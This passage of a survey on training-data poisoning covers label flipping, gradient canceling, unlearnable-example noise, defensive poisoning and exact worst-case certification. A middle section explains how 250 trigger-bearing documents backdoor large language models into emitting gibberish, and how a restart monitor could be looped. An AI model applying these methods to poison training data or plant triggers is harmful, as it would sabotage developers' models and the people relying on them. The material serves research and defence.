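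The published proof that the choice of labels is the best possible at each epoch holds if the attacker may relabel every controlled example, but not if the number of flips is limited. Suppose the attacker controls two examples, both labelled 1, with scores of −1 and 5, and may flip one. The published rule picks the example with the lowest score, which already has the label 1, so nothing changes. Changing the other label to 0 would reduce the sum of $s_i y_i$, which the attacker wants to minimise, from 4 to −1. A better rule would rank the flips that lower the sum by the size of their scores, so the reported results may understate what an attacker can do with a limited number of flips.

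Even a perfect choice at each epoch would not be the best attack on the whole run, because the rule is based only on the next step and not on where that step leaves the model. Planning ahead made a large difference in the clustering task of Zhang, Zhu and Lessard. A planned label attack on logistic regression might need less data than the greedy one.

### What the access is worth

The attacks that came closest to stopping learning also assumed the most access. The table compares them with Gradient Canceling and the synthetic-image attack on MNIST by Li and colleagues, which both plant data once.

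| Attack | Sees weights during training | New poison during training | Controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | No | No | 3 added examples per 100 clean | ResNet-18 loses 13.7 points |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | 200 added images, 0.33% | Accuracy mostly about 87% instead of 96% |
| Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi | Every step | Every step | 1% of each batch | Three of four runs diverge |
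| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | Every epoch | Every epoch | Labels of under 25% of the data | Near-random accuracy |

The models and tasks differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of access. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, for example, did not compare their attack with labels chosen once. But there is a mathematical reason to expect a large effect. A fixed dataset defines a fixed loss. If that loss is smooth, gradient descent on the full dataset with small enough steps never increases it. To prevent convergence, an attacker who plants data once must therefore rely on steps that are too large, batches that conflict, or units that stop learning. Making new poison at every step changes the loss each time, so this guarantee no longer applies.

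Making new poison during training also keeps the attack effective for longer. Once a network fits a poisoned example, that example's gradient shrinks and its effect fades. An attacker who can see the weights can then make another example that the network does not yet fit.

For the same reason, an attacker who fills 1% of every batch with new images can submit far more poison than one who fills 1% of a fixed dataset. Over 50 epochs, the new images add up to about half the size of the clean training set. If they were all added to that set, they would make up a third of the combined data. The runs that diverged may have needed only the earliest images.

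Few attackers would have this combination of powers. Participants in federated learning regularly receive the current weights, but they usually send back gradients or model updates, so they could send false gradients without poisoning any data. People who contribute data to a central trainer don't normally see the weights, let alone at every step. The clearest candidates are insiders and people who contribute data to a system that publishes its model as it learns. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi leave for future work attackers who must estimate the weights from a surrogate model and attackers who can make poison only a limited number of times.

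An attacker who can plant data only once can still train a surrogate model, choose target weights that need little poison, and use Gradient Canceling. But the attacker has to guess the starting weights and the order of the data, and the best attacks so far have damaged networks without stopping them from learning.

Poison on the web must also get through data collection to affect training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether content that outsiders inject into web pages reaches a language model's training data after crawling, text extraction and quality filtering. Filters may remove the poison before training, especially if the attack relies on unnatural text.

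### Backdoors in large language models

The best-known result on poisoning large language models appears to contradict this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

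This attack is the kind of backdoor mentioned in the first section, although Souly and colleagues call it a denial-of-service attack. It makes a model write gibberish after a trigger and normally otherwise. Each poisoned document begins with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. The trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already indicates noticeably degraded text.

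The attack depends on successful learning, because the model has to learn to link the trigger to gibberish from a few hundred examples while also learning ordinary language. The poison also has almost no effect on the cumulative training loss. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. Even if each of these added 12 nats to the loss, roughly the loss from guessing among 200,000 equally likely tokens, the average over 260 billion training tokens would rise by only about 0.00002 nats.

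There is also little reason to expect that a constant number of documents could prevent learning in general. Clean text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does not counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents. An attack without a trigger has to make the model worse on ordinary text, and every clean document counteracts that. The share of poison then matters, as it does when poison has to cancel a clean gradient. Clean data can weaken even a backdoor. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further clean training slowly reduced the effect.

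### Untriggered damage and noise in pretraining

No research from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an attacker can stop a language model's pretraining without using a trigger. The closest evidence comes from random corruption and accidental instability.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how random poison affects a model's performance on clean text. They trained pairs of models that differed only in their data and compared them after the same amount of training. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is poison, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly follows

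$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth problem would normally give an exponent of $a = 2$. A small share $\varepsilon$ of poison moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance, so ten times less poison would do a hundred times less harm. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training. Halder and colleagues suggest this may be because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, and a finite training run captures only part of it.

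This work used larger shares of poisoned data than research on backdoors did. It also covered small degradations, in which the model keeps learning but does somewhat worse than it would have without the poison.

Random noise can make training fail outright. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) mixed random tokens into clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. They ran each setting with 20 different random seeds, and none of the runs on clean data diverged.

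The kind of noise made a large difference. Drawing the random tokens from a set of five caused more divergence than drawing them from the whole vocabulary, though the choice of those five hardly mattered. Inserting random tokens between clean ones caused more divergence than overwriting clean ones. In a model with 540 million parameters, no runs diverged when noise made up 30% of the tokens, and all of them did at 70%. Deeper models diverged more easily. In a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters, 3 of 20 runs diverged at 5% noise.

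These results matter for an attacker who plants data once, because the noise was fixed in advance and did not depend on the weights. But the noise was in every document, so an attacker would need to control the whole corpus. The amount of noise is also very large. In the biggest dataset that Souly and colleagues used, 5% would be 13 billion tokens, about 31,000 times as many as their 250 documents contained.

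Zhang and colleagues also prevented divergence in every run, even at 70% noise, with a standard change to the model called QK-layernorm. It normalises the two vectors that produce each attention score, which determines how strongly one token in a transformer draws on another. Without it, these scores grew very large in the noisy runs, though not as large as in runs that diverged because the learning rate was too high. Noise optimised by an attacker might be more disruptive than random tokens, but nobody seems to have tested this.

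Ordinary web data can also disturb training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on the open language model OLMo 2, reports that many of the batches in which the loss or the gradient suddenly jumped contained long repetitions of a short sequence of tokens. Removing documents with 32 or more repetitions, and ignoring the loss on any such repetitions that remained, made these spikes less common. But the same sequence could cause a spike in a large model and not in a small one, or stop causing one after the data was reshuffled.

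*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, gives even clearer evidence that the data alone does not determine the spikes. Its models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters received the same batches at every step. The smaller model had 509 spikes, including those on training branches that the developers later discarded, and the larger one had 105. Two other models that shared their batches had 226 and 33 spikes.

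Removing the batches that set off spikes does not solve the problem either. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues skipped those batches and restored the optimiser's earlier state, but this only delayed the next spikes. They conclude that the causes lie partly in the parameters or the optimiser. Similarly, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that some training runs of a chemistry model never recovered from a spike, and that its developers could not trace the spikes to particular examples.

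An attacker who wanted to cause spikes would therefore need to know a lot about the model's state, and the damage might not last, because developers of large models already expect spikes and recover from them. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's PaLM had about 20 spikes during training, and its developers handled them by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batch responsible. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, reports that long spikes can push benchmark results close to random. Ling's developers skip the affected update and return the data to a random later batch, where poisoned data could do harm again.

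An attacker may also be able to stall training by exploiting automatic recovery. *K2-Horizon* describes a monitor that restarts training from a recent checkpoint when the loss stays high, but the monitor has no safeguard against restarting from the same checkpoint repeatedly. A batch that triggered a restart every time could keep the run in a loop until an engineer intervened, stopping progress without damaging the model.

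## Why do some availability attacks lower the training loss instead of raising it?

Some availability attacks rely on the fact that a model can fit its training examples well without learning anything that works on new ones. They add faint noise to the training images that reveals each image's label, so the model learns to recognise the noise instead of the picture. The training loss falls quickly, but the model fails on images without the noise.

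Researchers call such images unlearnable examples. The labels stay correct, so these are clean-label attacks. The person adding the noise is often the owner of the images, who wants to make them useless to anyone training on them without permission.

### Making the loss small on purpose

Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced the best-known method, error-minimising noise, in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). A poisoner normally tries to raise a loss that the learner is trying to lower. With error-minimising noise, both of them lower it:

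$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the noise added to image $i$. The usual limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. People can hardly see the difference.

The poisoner trains a surrogate network on the noisy images for a few steps, adjusts the noise to lower the surrogate's loss further, and repeats this until the loss falls below a chosen threshold. The victim later trains a new network on the finished images.

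Some availability attacks lower the training loss because a model learns almost nothing from an example whose loss is already near zero. With logistic loss, an example's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by a factor of size $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the model's score in favour of the label. The factor is 0.5 when $m = 0$ and 0.0067 when $m = 5$, so for the same feature vector, an example with $m = 5$ moves the parameters about 75 times less.

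This example, which isn't from any of the papers, shows the effect on a single training step. A linear classifier has two inputs, a real feature and the noise. The real feature has size 1 and points to the correct label in 80% of images and to the wrong one in the rest. The noise has size 2 and always points to the correct label. Both weights start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and each step uses all the images.

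| | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the first step | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Loss after the first step | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Weight on the real feature after the first step | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Increase in that weight at the second step | 0.226 | 0.042 |

The noise doesn't affect what the classifier learns about the real feature at the first step. But by the second step the loss is so low that the weight on the real feature grows less than a fifth as much as it would on clean images.

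This classifier would still label 80% of clean images correctly, because any positive weight on the real feature is enough. Small gradients alone therefore don't explain a complete failure. A deep network is probably more vulnerable because it has to learn its features over many steps, and the gradient can shrink too much before it finishes.

There is some direct evidence that the gradients fade. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a network's parameters moved during training. In a network that started from random parameters, they moved much less on images with error-minimising noise than on clean ones. In a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they moved about as far on both, and the network learned to recognise the real content of the noisy images.

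### The shortcut explanation

Fading gradients explain why a network stops learning, but not what it has learned by then. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed that the noise acts as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. To test this, they separated the noise of several attacks from the images, gave each piece of noise its image's label, and checked whether a linear classifier could fit these labels.

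| Data | Training accuracy of a linear classifier (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9 |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0 |
| DeepConfuse noise | 100.0 |
| NTGA noise | 100.0 |
| Adversarial noise, untargeted | 91.5 |
| Adversarial noise, targeted | 100.0 |

DeepConfuse and NTGA generate noise to maximise a model's loss on clean data after it trains on the poisoned images, while adversarial noise maximises the loss of a model that is already trained. Despite these different objectives, the noise from all three attacks is almost linearly separable by class, but the images themselves are not.

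Noise this faint can still be a strong signal because it is spread over so many values. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255 in a pattern that identifies the class, a linear model with matching weights can add up the changes to a total of about 96 times the full range of a single value.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether separable noise is enough by making some without any optimisation. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around that corner, and turned each point into an image by repeating every coordinate over an 8×8-pixel patch. When they added this noise to CIFAR-10, the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 94.69% to 13.54%, compared with 19.93% for error-minimising noise. The noise took less than three seconds to generate, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise.

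Without the patches, the noise was still separable, but networks trained with the usual random cropping and flipping kept a high test accuracy. Separability is therefore not enough, because the pattern must also survive the changes that training makes to the images. It probably also has to be easy for a convolutional network to learn.

Linear separability is also not necessary for every kind of training. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) points out that effective noise against contrastive learning is much less separable. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) offers a different explanation based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The shortcut explanation still has the strongest experimental support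 for ordinary supervised training, because Yu and colleagues used it to build an attack that works.

### Raising the loss of a different model

The untargeted and targeted adversarial noise in the table comes from Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They first train a network on clean data and freeze its parameters $\theta^*$. Then they choose the noise that makes this network as wrong as possible:

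$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i,\theta^*),\,y_i\big)$$

In the targeted version, they instead push every image of a class towards one particular wrong class.

Error-maximising noise raises the loss only for the frozen network. The victim trains a new network, which finds other parameters and fits the poisoned images almost perfectly. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 correctly labelled 99.99% of its poisoned CIFAR-10 training images but only 6.16% of the clean originals. Its accuracy on clean test images was 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

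Fowl and colleagues explain this by what the noise contains. To make the frozen network see a dog as a cat, the noise adds features that networks associate with cats. The image keeps the label "dog", so the victim learns that cat features mean "dog", and when it later sees a clean cat it answers "dog". Three results support this account:

- Networks trained on the targeted noise confused the same pairs of classes that the poisoner had chosen.
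- When Fowl and colleagues replaced the labels with the frozen network's wrong answers, so that cat features had the label "cat" again, test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.
- Random noise of the same maximum size hardly mattered, with accuracy still at 90.52%.

The first result also explains how accuracy can fall below chance. A network that has learned consistently wrong associations is right less than a tenth of the time, which is the rate for a network that has learned nothing.

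Adversarial noise has to be strong to work as poison. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues found it ineffective when they made it with 20 optimisation steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250.

### Headline results and newer attacks

Most early attacks assumed that the victim would start from random parameters. Many developers start from a pretrained network instead, and Li, Xu and colleagues found that this makes the noise much less effective. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on images with error-minimising noise, compared with 84.10% when trained on clean images. The strongest of the six older attacks they tested reduced accuracy to 23.17%.

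The paper's own attack, BAIT, reduced it to 14.40%. BAIT repeatedly trains a pretrained surrogate on noisy images with their true labels, then adjusts the noise for each class so that the surrogate assigns that class to any image carrying it. For example, a dog with the noise for "ship" should be classified as a ship. The noise then overrides the features that the network has already learned, instead of relying on the network to learn the noise first.

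The table gives some of the main results, all with noise on every training image.

| Attack | Dataset and network | Limit on noise | Accuracy after clean training (%) | Accuracy after poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 94.69 | 19.93 |
| Fowl and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 94.56 | 6.25 |
| Fowl and colleagues, 2021, targeted | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 66.56 | 1.45 |
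| Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 84.10 | 14.40 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 55.73 | 20.77 |

Random guessing would give 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the CIFAR-100 result is much further from complete failure than the CIFAR-10 results. On ImageNet, the untargeted noise reduced accuracy only to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the noise pushes images towards a small number of the thousand classes, which makes it less useful for telling classes apart, so the victim model ignores it.

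Newer attacks on networks that start from random parameters have little room left for improvement on CIFAR-10. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports accuracies between 10.37% and 12.88% when the victim alters images during training in one of four common ways. Error-minimising noise gave 10.54% to 18.14% in the same tests.

### Why some clean data defeats the noise

These accuracies depend on poisoning the whole dataset. Yu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise on 90% of the images and reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 82.6% from training on the clean 10% alone. The 45,000 noisy images were therefore nearly useless but did no harm. Results for adversarial noise were similar, and *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) also reports accuracy close to that of training on the clean part alone.

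In the example with two inputs, a clean image lacks the shortcut, so its loss stays high after the classifier has learned to use the noise. At the second step, an average clean image would raise the weight on the real feature by 0.226, more than five times as much as a noisy one. The few clean images then supply much of the gradient, and the classifier can lower their loss only by using real features. A shortcut removes only the contribution of the examples that carry it, while an attack that cancels the clean gradient has to outweigh the clean examples.

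An owner can protect some classes without altering the others. When Yu and colleagues put error-minimising noise on every image of one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.4%, while the other nine averaged 94.6%. In a face dataset of 10,575 people, error-minimising noise on the images of 50 people reduced accuracy on those 50 to about 16%, and the targeted noise of Fowl and colleagues reduced it to 8%. Anyone wanting this protection must still alter nearly all the pictures of themselves that a trainer might find, including those posted by other people.

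In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2025) tried to make the noise harmful even when the victim has clean data. They argue that the usual formulation is self-defeating here, because the attacker wants a high loss on clean images while the victim directly minimises the loss on other clean images from the same distribution.

Their attack therefore aims at a chosen set of bad parameters, much as Gradient Canceling does. They train one network on clean images and copies of the attacker's images with random wrong labels. They train a second network on the same clean images and correctly labelled, noisy copies of the same attacker's images. At each step they adjust the noise so that the second network's parameters move closer to the first's. The table gives the resulting accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 94% when the network is trained on clean data.

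| Limit on noise | 20% of images noisy | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16/255 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25/255 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

At the usual noise limit of 8/255, the attack hardly works. At 25/255, about a tenth of the full colour range, it does real damage once at least 40% of the images are noisy. Earlier attacks with the same limit were much weaker, leaving accuracy at 86% or more even when 80% of the images were noisy. Still, the attack is far from preventing learning, and the larger noise is easier to see. A victim who collects images from several sources can also train a separate model on each and discard any source whose model does badly on clean images. In tests by Yu and Sakuma, this method identified the poisoned sources every time.

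### Changing the training method

The noise usually transfers well between network architectures. Fowl and colleagues made their noise with a ResNet-18, and it reduced the accuracy of four other kinds of network to between 6% and 11% on CIFAR-10. The noise transfers much less well between training methods. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training with contrastive methods, including a supervised one that also uses the labels. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 with noise on every image.

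| Noise | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | Four unsupervised contrastive methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.59 | 94.75 | 91–92 |
| Error-minimising | 18.47 | 89.04 | 89 |
| Adversarial, targeted | 6.94 | 60.62 | 75–77 |
| Contrastive, made for SimCLR | 93.80 | 94.21 | 39–87 |
| Liu and colleagues | 37.34 | 41.72 | 16–39 |

A victim who switches to contrastive training can therefore undo nearly all the damage from error-minimising noise. Likewise, noise made for SimCLR, an unsupervised method, has almost no effect on supervised training.

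Liu and colleagues make their noise by alternating between the two kinds of training on a shared network and lowering the loss of both. The noise works against all six methods but is weaker against supervised training than noise made for that purpose. Targeting both kinds of training weakened the noise much less on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, where no method exceeded 4.57%. Even this noise lost most of its effect when some of the training images were clean.

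*SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, lists other variants designed to withstand particular training methods or to work without knowing the labels. This variety is a problem for data owners, who have to choose the noise before publishing an image and can't change copies already downloaded, while a trainer can try new methods on those copies for years. One response is to look for guarantees, as in Provably Unlearnable Examples, an earlier method that *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes as deriving an upper bound on the accuracy a trainer could achieve.

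### Poisoning as a defence for machines

Defensive poisoning can also protect industrial equipment. An intruder who records the signals between a controller and a machine can train a model of how the machine behaves (system identification) and use it to plan interference that operators won't notice. Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026) try to spoil that model by slightly altering the signals the intruder records (*Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*).

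Fernandes and colleagues use a method close to that of Fowl and colleagues. The defender trains 30 networks to predict a motor's speed, computes which changes to the recorded speeds would most increase each network's prediction error, and averages those changes across the networks. The defender then adds the average to the recordings just after the motor switches on or off, when the signals are most informative about its behaviour. The intruder's networks train on the altered recordings, and Fernandes and colleagues measure those networks' largest error on clean recordings.

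On a simulated motor, this error was typically a little over twice as large as with random noise of the same strength. Against N4SID, a standard method for fitting linear models, it was about nine times as large. The comparison leaves out eight networks with extreme errors, most of them unstable. All eight had trained on random noise, so omitting them makes random noise look less harmful than it was, at least in those runs.

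Fernandes and colleagues intend the method for decoy systems, because altered signals could disturb a real machine. They assume the intruder uses the same network architecture and training procedure as the defender. They also note that averaging several recordings of the motor switching on might reveal the repeated pattern.

### Damage that appears after deployment

Anyone with clean validation data can easily detect unlearnable examples, because the model's training accuracy is high and its validation accuracy is very low. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes noise meant to avoid this gap by leaving accuracy on clean images normal, while making the trained model fail when its inputs change slightly.

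They do this through the curvature of the loss with respect to the input image, rather than the parameters. Near an image where the slope is close to zero, a small change $h$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h^{\top}Hh$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If the curvature is large, a model can have a low loss on the image itself and a high loss on a slightly blurred or noisy version of it. The attacker alternates between training a surrogate on both clean and poisoned images, and choosing the noise that minimises

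$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta,\theta),\,y\big) - \operatorname{tr}(H^{\top}H)$$

The first term keeps the poisoned image easy to fit, and the second rewards high curvature around it. Computing $H$ in full takes about eight seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so He and colleagues use a faster approximation that measures the curvature in one direction at a time.

On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 had 72% accuracy with or without the poison, but by one measure, the smallest image change that could cause an error was about a third as large for the poisoned network as for the clean one. On CIFAR-10, the poison lowered a VGG16 network's accuracy on unaltered test images from 89% to 75%. Adding Gaussian noise to the test images reduced the clean network's accuracy to 80% and the poisoned network's to 45%. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice the drop to 75%, so the claim that poisoned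 networks behave normally holds for only some datasets.

### What a falling loss curve can show

A steadily falling training loss is good evidence that the optimiser is working. It is evidence against attacks that make training stall or diverge, but not against unlearnable examples, because the recorded loss can be close to zero while the loss on clean data is very high. An attacker who maximises the recorded loss over the whole run would never choose error-minimising noise, and an upper limit on that loss would not restrict such noise.

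An unusually fast fall in training loss can be a warning of poisoning. In the example with two inputs, the loss after one step was 0.11 instead of 0.61, and Liu and colleagues observed that supervised networks fit some kinds of poisoned data within a few epochs. But an owner can tell that the fall is unusually fast only by comparing it with training on similar clean data, and the loss also falls quickly on some clean datasets because they are easy to learn.

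Validation helps only if the poisoner has not altered the validation images. If the owner sets aside part of the scraped dataset, those images carry the poisoner's noise too, and the shortcut may well work on them. Even a clean validation set can miss deferred poisoning. To detect it, the owner has to test the model on images with added noise or other small changes.

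## How can the worst possible attack be computed or bounded?

Testing attacks on a model gives only a lower bound on the worst possible damage. Finding the maximum means accounting for every dataset the attacker could produce within the budget. Sosnin and colleagues do this exactly for small linear models by writing the attack, the training run and the evaluation as a single optimisation problem. Other researchers compute an upper bound on the damage, which takes much less computation but may be far above what any attacker could achieve.

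### Training as a set of constraints

A mixed-integer program maximises or minimises a quantity subject to constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The variables in Sosnin and colleagues' program include the corrupted features and labels, every prediction, loss and gradient, and a separate copy of the model's parameters for each training step. The constraints restrict these variables to combinations of values that training on the corrupted data would produce.

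Each training example $i$ has a binary variable $s_i$, which is 1 if the attacker may change the example and 0 if not. For a classifier with labels 0 and 1, a bounded attack on features and labels becomes

$$x_i-\epsilon s_i\le\tilde x_i\le x_i+\epsilon s_i,\qquad y_i(1-s_i)\le\tilde y_i\le y_i(1-s_i)+s_i,\qquad \sum_i s_i\le n$$

When $s_i=0$, the upper and lower limits coincide, so the example doesn't change. When $s_i=1$, each feature can move by up to $\epsilon$ and the label can be 0 or 1.

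Each layer of the model computes $u = Wz + b$ from its input $z$. In a trained network, the weights $W$ are fixed numbers. Here the poison affects the weights, so they are variables after the first update, and the constraint multiplies two variables. Such products make the program quadratic and much harder to solve than a linear one.

A ReLU, whose output is $z=\max(0,u)$, needs a binary variable $a$ for whether the unit is active. If $u$ always lies between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$, the constraints are

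$$u\le z\le u-L(1-a),\qquad 0\le z\le Ua$$

For example, if $L=-2$ and $U=3$, the constraints allow only the correct output for both $u=1.5$ and $u=-1$. When $u=1.5$, setting $a=1$ forces $z$ to be 1.5, and $a=0$ is impossible because $z$ would have to be both 0 and at least 1.5. When $u=-1$, setting $a=0$ forces $z$ to be 0, and $a=1$ is impossible because $z$ would have to be both at least 0 and at most −1.

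The hinge loss works the same way. With labels of 0 and 1 and a model score of $\hat y$, it is $\max(0,r)$, where $r=1-(2\tilde y-1)\hat y$. Let the binary variable $h$ be 1 when $r$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Differentiating $r$ with respect to $\hat y$ gives $-(2\tilde y-1)$, so the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat y}=-(2\tilde y-1)\,h$$

Sosnin and colleagues print $-2\tilde y h$ instead, which appears to have lost a term. Their version would double the push from examples labelled 1 and give examples labelled 0 no push. Flipping a label from 1 to 0 would then remove the example's influence instead of reversing it. The slip is probably only in the text, because *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, has the correct gradient for labels of −1 and 1. It doesn't affect the denial-of-service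 experiment, which uses squared error.

The rest of the backward pass follows the chain rule. The gradient passing back through a ReLU is multiplied by $a$, which is already in the program, and each parameter update adds a linear constraint. A denial-of-service attack maximises the sum of the loss variables. An attack on test accuracy needs extra constraints for a forward pass with the final parameters on every test example, and a binary variable for each prediction.

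Programs like this grow quickly. The sixteen-update Iris run from the first section needs about 500 binary variables: 80 for the choice of examples, 80 for their labels, 320 for the hinge losses and 20 for the test predictions. A hidden layer of 50 ReLUs would add 17,000.

### Branch and bound

A solver first relaxes the program by letting the binary variables take fractional values and replacing each product of two variables with linear bounds. The relaxed problem is easier to solve and still includes every real attack, so its maximum is at least as high as the damage from the worst one. The solver then splits the problem in two by fixing a binary variable at 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and relaxes each branch again. It can discard any branch whose relaxed maximum is below the damage of an attack it has already found.

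The solver therefore has both a lower and an upper bound on the damage the worst attack can do. Any solution that meets all the original constraints is a real poisoned dataset, and training on it would do exactly the stated damage, so the most damaging one found so far gives the lower bound. The highest upper limit among the remaining branches is a certificate that no attack within the budget can do more. When the two bounds are equal, the attack is optimal and the certificate is exact.

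The following example isn't from any of the papers. A learner starts at $w=0$ and moves $w$ halfway towards each of four labels, all of which are truly 0. The attacker can change one label to 1 and wants to maximise the sum of $w^2$ after each of the four updates. If $w$ lies between 0 and some limit $U$, then $w^2\le Uw$, so the linear function $Uw$ can replace the square as an upper bound. The simplest limits for the four updates are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, the values $w$ would take if all four labels changed. Since only one label can change, $w$ never exceeds 0.5.

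| Stage | Best attack so far | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest limits on $w$ | 0.328 (second label) | 0.711 |
| $w$ at most 0.5 | 0.332 (first label) | 0.469 |
| After branching on the first label | 0.332 | 0.438 |
| After branching on the second label | 0.332 | 0.375 |
| After branching on the third label | 0.332 | 0.332 |

The solver finds the best attack by the second row but needs three rounds of branching to prove that no attack is better. If the attacker cared only about the final model, the limit of 0.5 would give an upper bound of 0.25 on the damage. Changing the last label does that much damage, so no branching would be needed.

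### Faster attacks and tighter limits

Sosnin and colleagues add three methods to speed up the solver, one of which is a local search for better attacks. In a label-flipping attack, the choice of labels determines everything else in the program, so the search doesn't need to cover parameters or gradients. It starts from the solver's best attack, swaps a few poisoned labels for clean ones, and retrains the model on many such variants at once on a graphics processor. Any variant that does more damage is passed to the solver immediately. If none does, the search tries larger swaps.

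For budgets of about four flips or fewer, the local search can prove by itself that an attack is optimal, because it can try every possibility. With 100 training examples, there are 3.9 million ways to flip four labels but 75 million ways to flip five.

Another method tightens the limits $L$ and $U$, because loose limits weaken the relaxation. In the ReLU example, a fractional $a$ of 0.4 allows an output of 1.2 when the input is 0, and if the limits were ten times as wide, the output could reach 12. The most important limits are those on the model's scores for the test examples, because they include all the looseness built up over training. Computing the best lower and upper limits for each of 20 test examples would mean solving 40 further optimisation problems, each about as hard as the original. Sosnin and colleagues instead introduce one artificial test input that may lie anywhere in a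 region containing all the real ones, and find its lowest and highest possible scores. This takes only two problems, and the resulting limits hold for every test example.

The third method is for attackers who can replace examples entirely. In the standard program, the attacker might replace any example, so every example needs limits wide enough for any possible input. The third method instead keeps the $N$ original examples with their tight limits and adds $n$ artificial examples for the attacker to design, so only the artificial ones need wide limits. Binary variables control which original gradients drop out of each update and which artificial gradients replace them.

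Sosnin and colleagues tested these methods on a linear classifier for two kinds of iris, with a learning rate of 0.03 and an attacker who could replace 8 of the 80 training examples. Tightening the test-score limits made the certificate improve considerably faster, and adding the artificial examples sped it up further, but both had little effect on the attacks that the solver found. The local search found strong attacks quickly and substantially reduced the time needed to prove optimality.

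Tightening the limits on test scores helps only with attacks on test accuracy. The cumulative training loss doesn't depend on test predictions, so a denial-of-service certificate would need tighter limits on the scores during training.

### The optimal denial-of-service attack

The denial-of-service experiment trains a linear regression on 320 examples from a dataset of diabetes patients. The model uses ten features to predict how far the disease has progressed. Labels range from about 0 to 1, and the attacker may change 50 of them by up to 0.5 each but may not change the features. The solver found the attack that maximises the average recorded loss over the run and proved it optimal within the one-hour limit. Under this attack the training loss oscillates instead of settling, and Sosnin and colleagues conclude that the attacker can prevent stable convergence.

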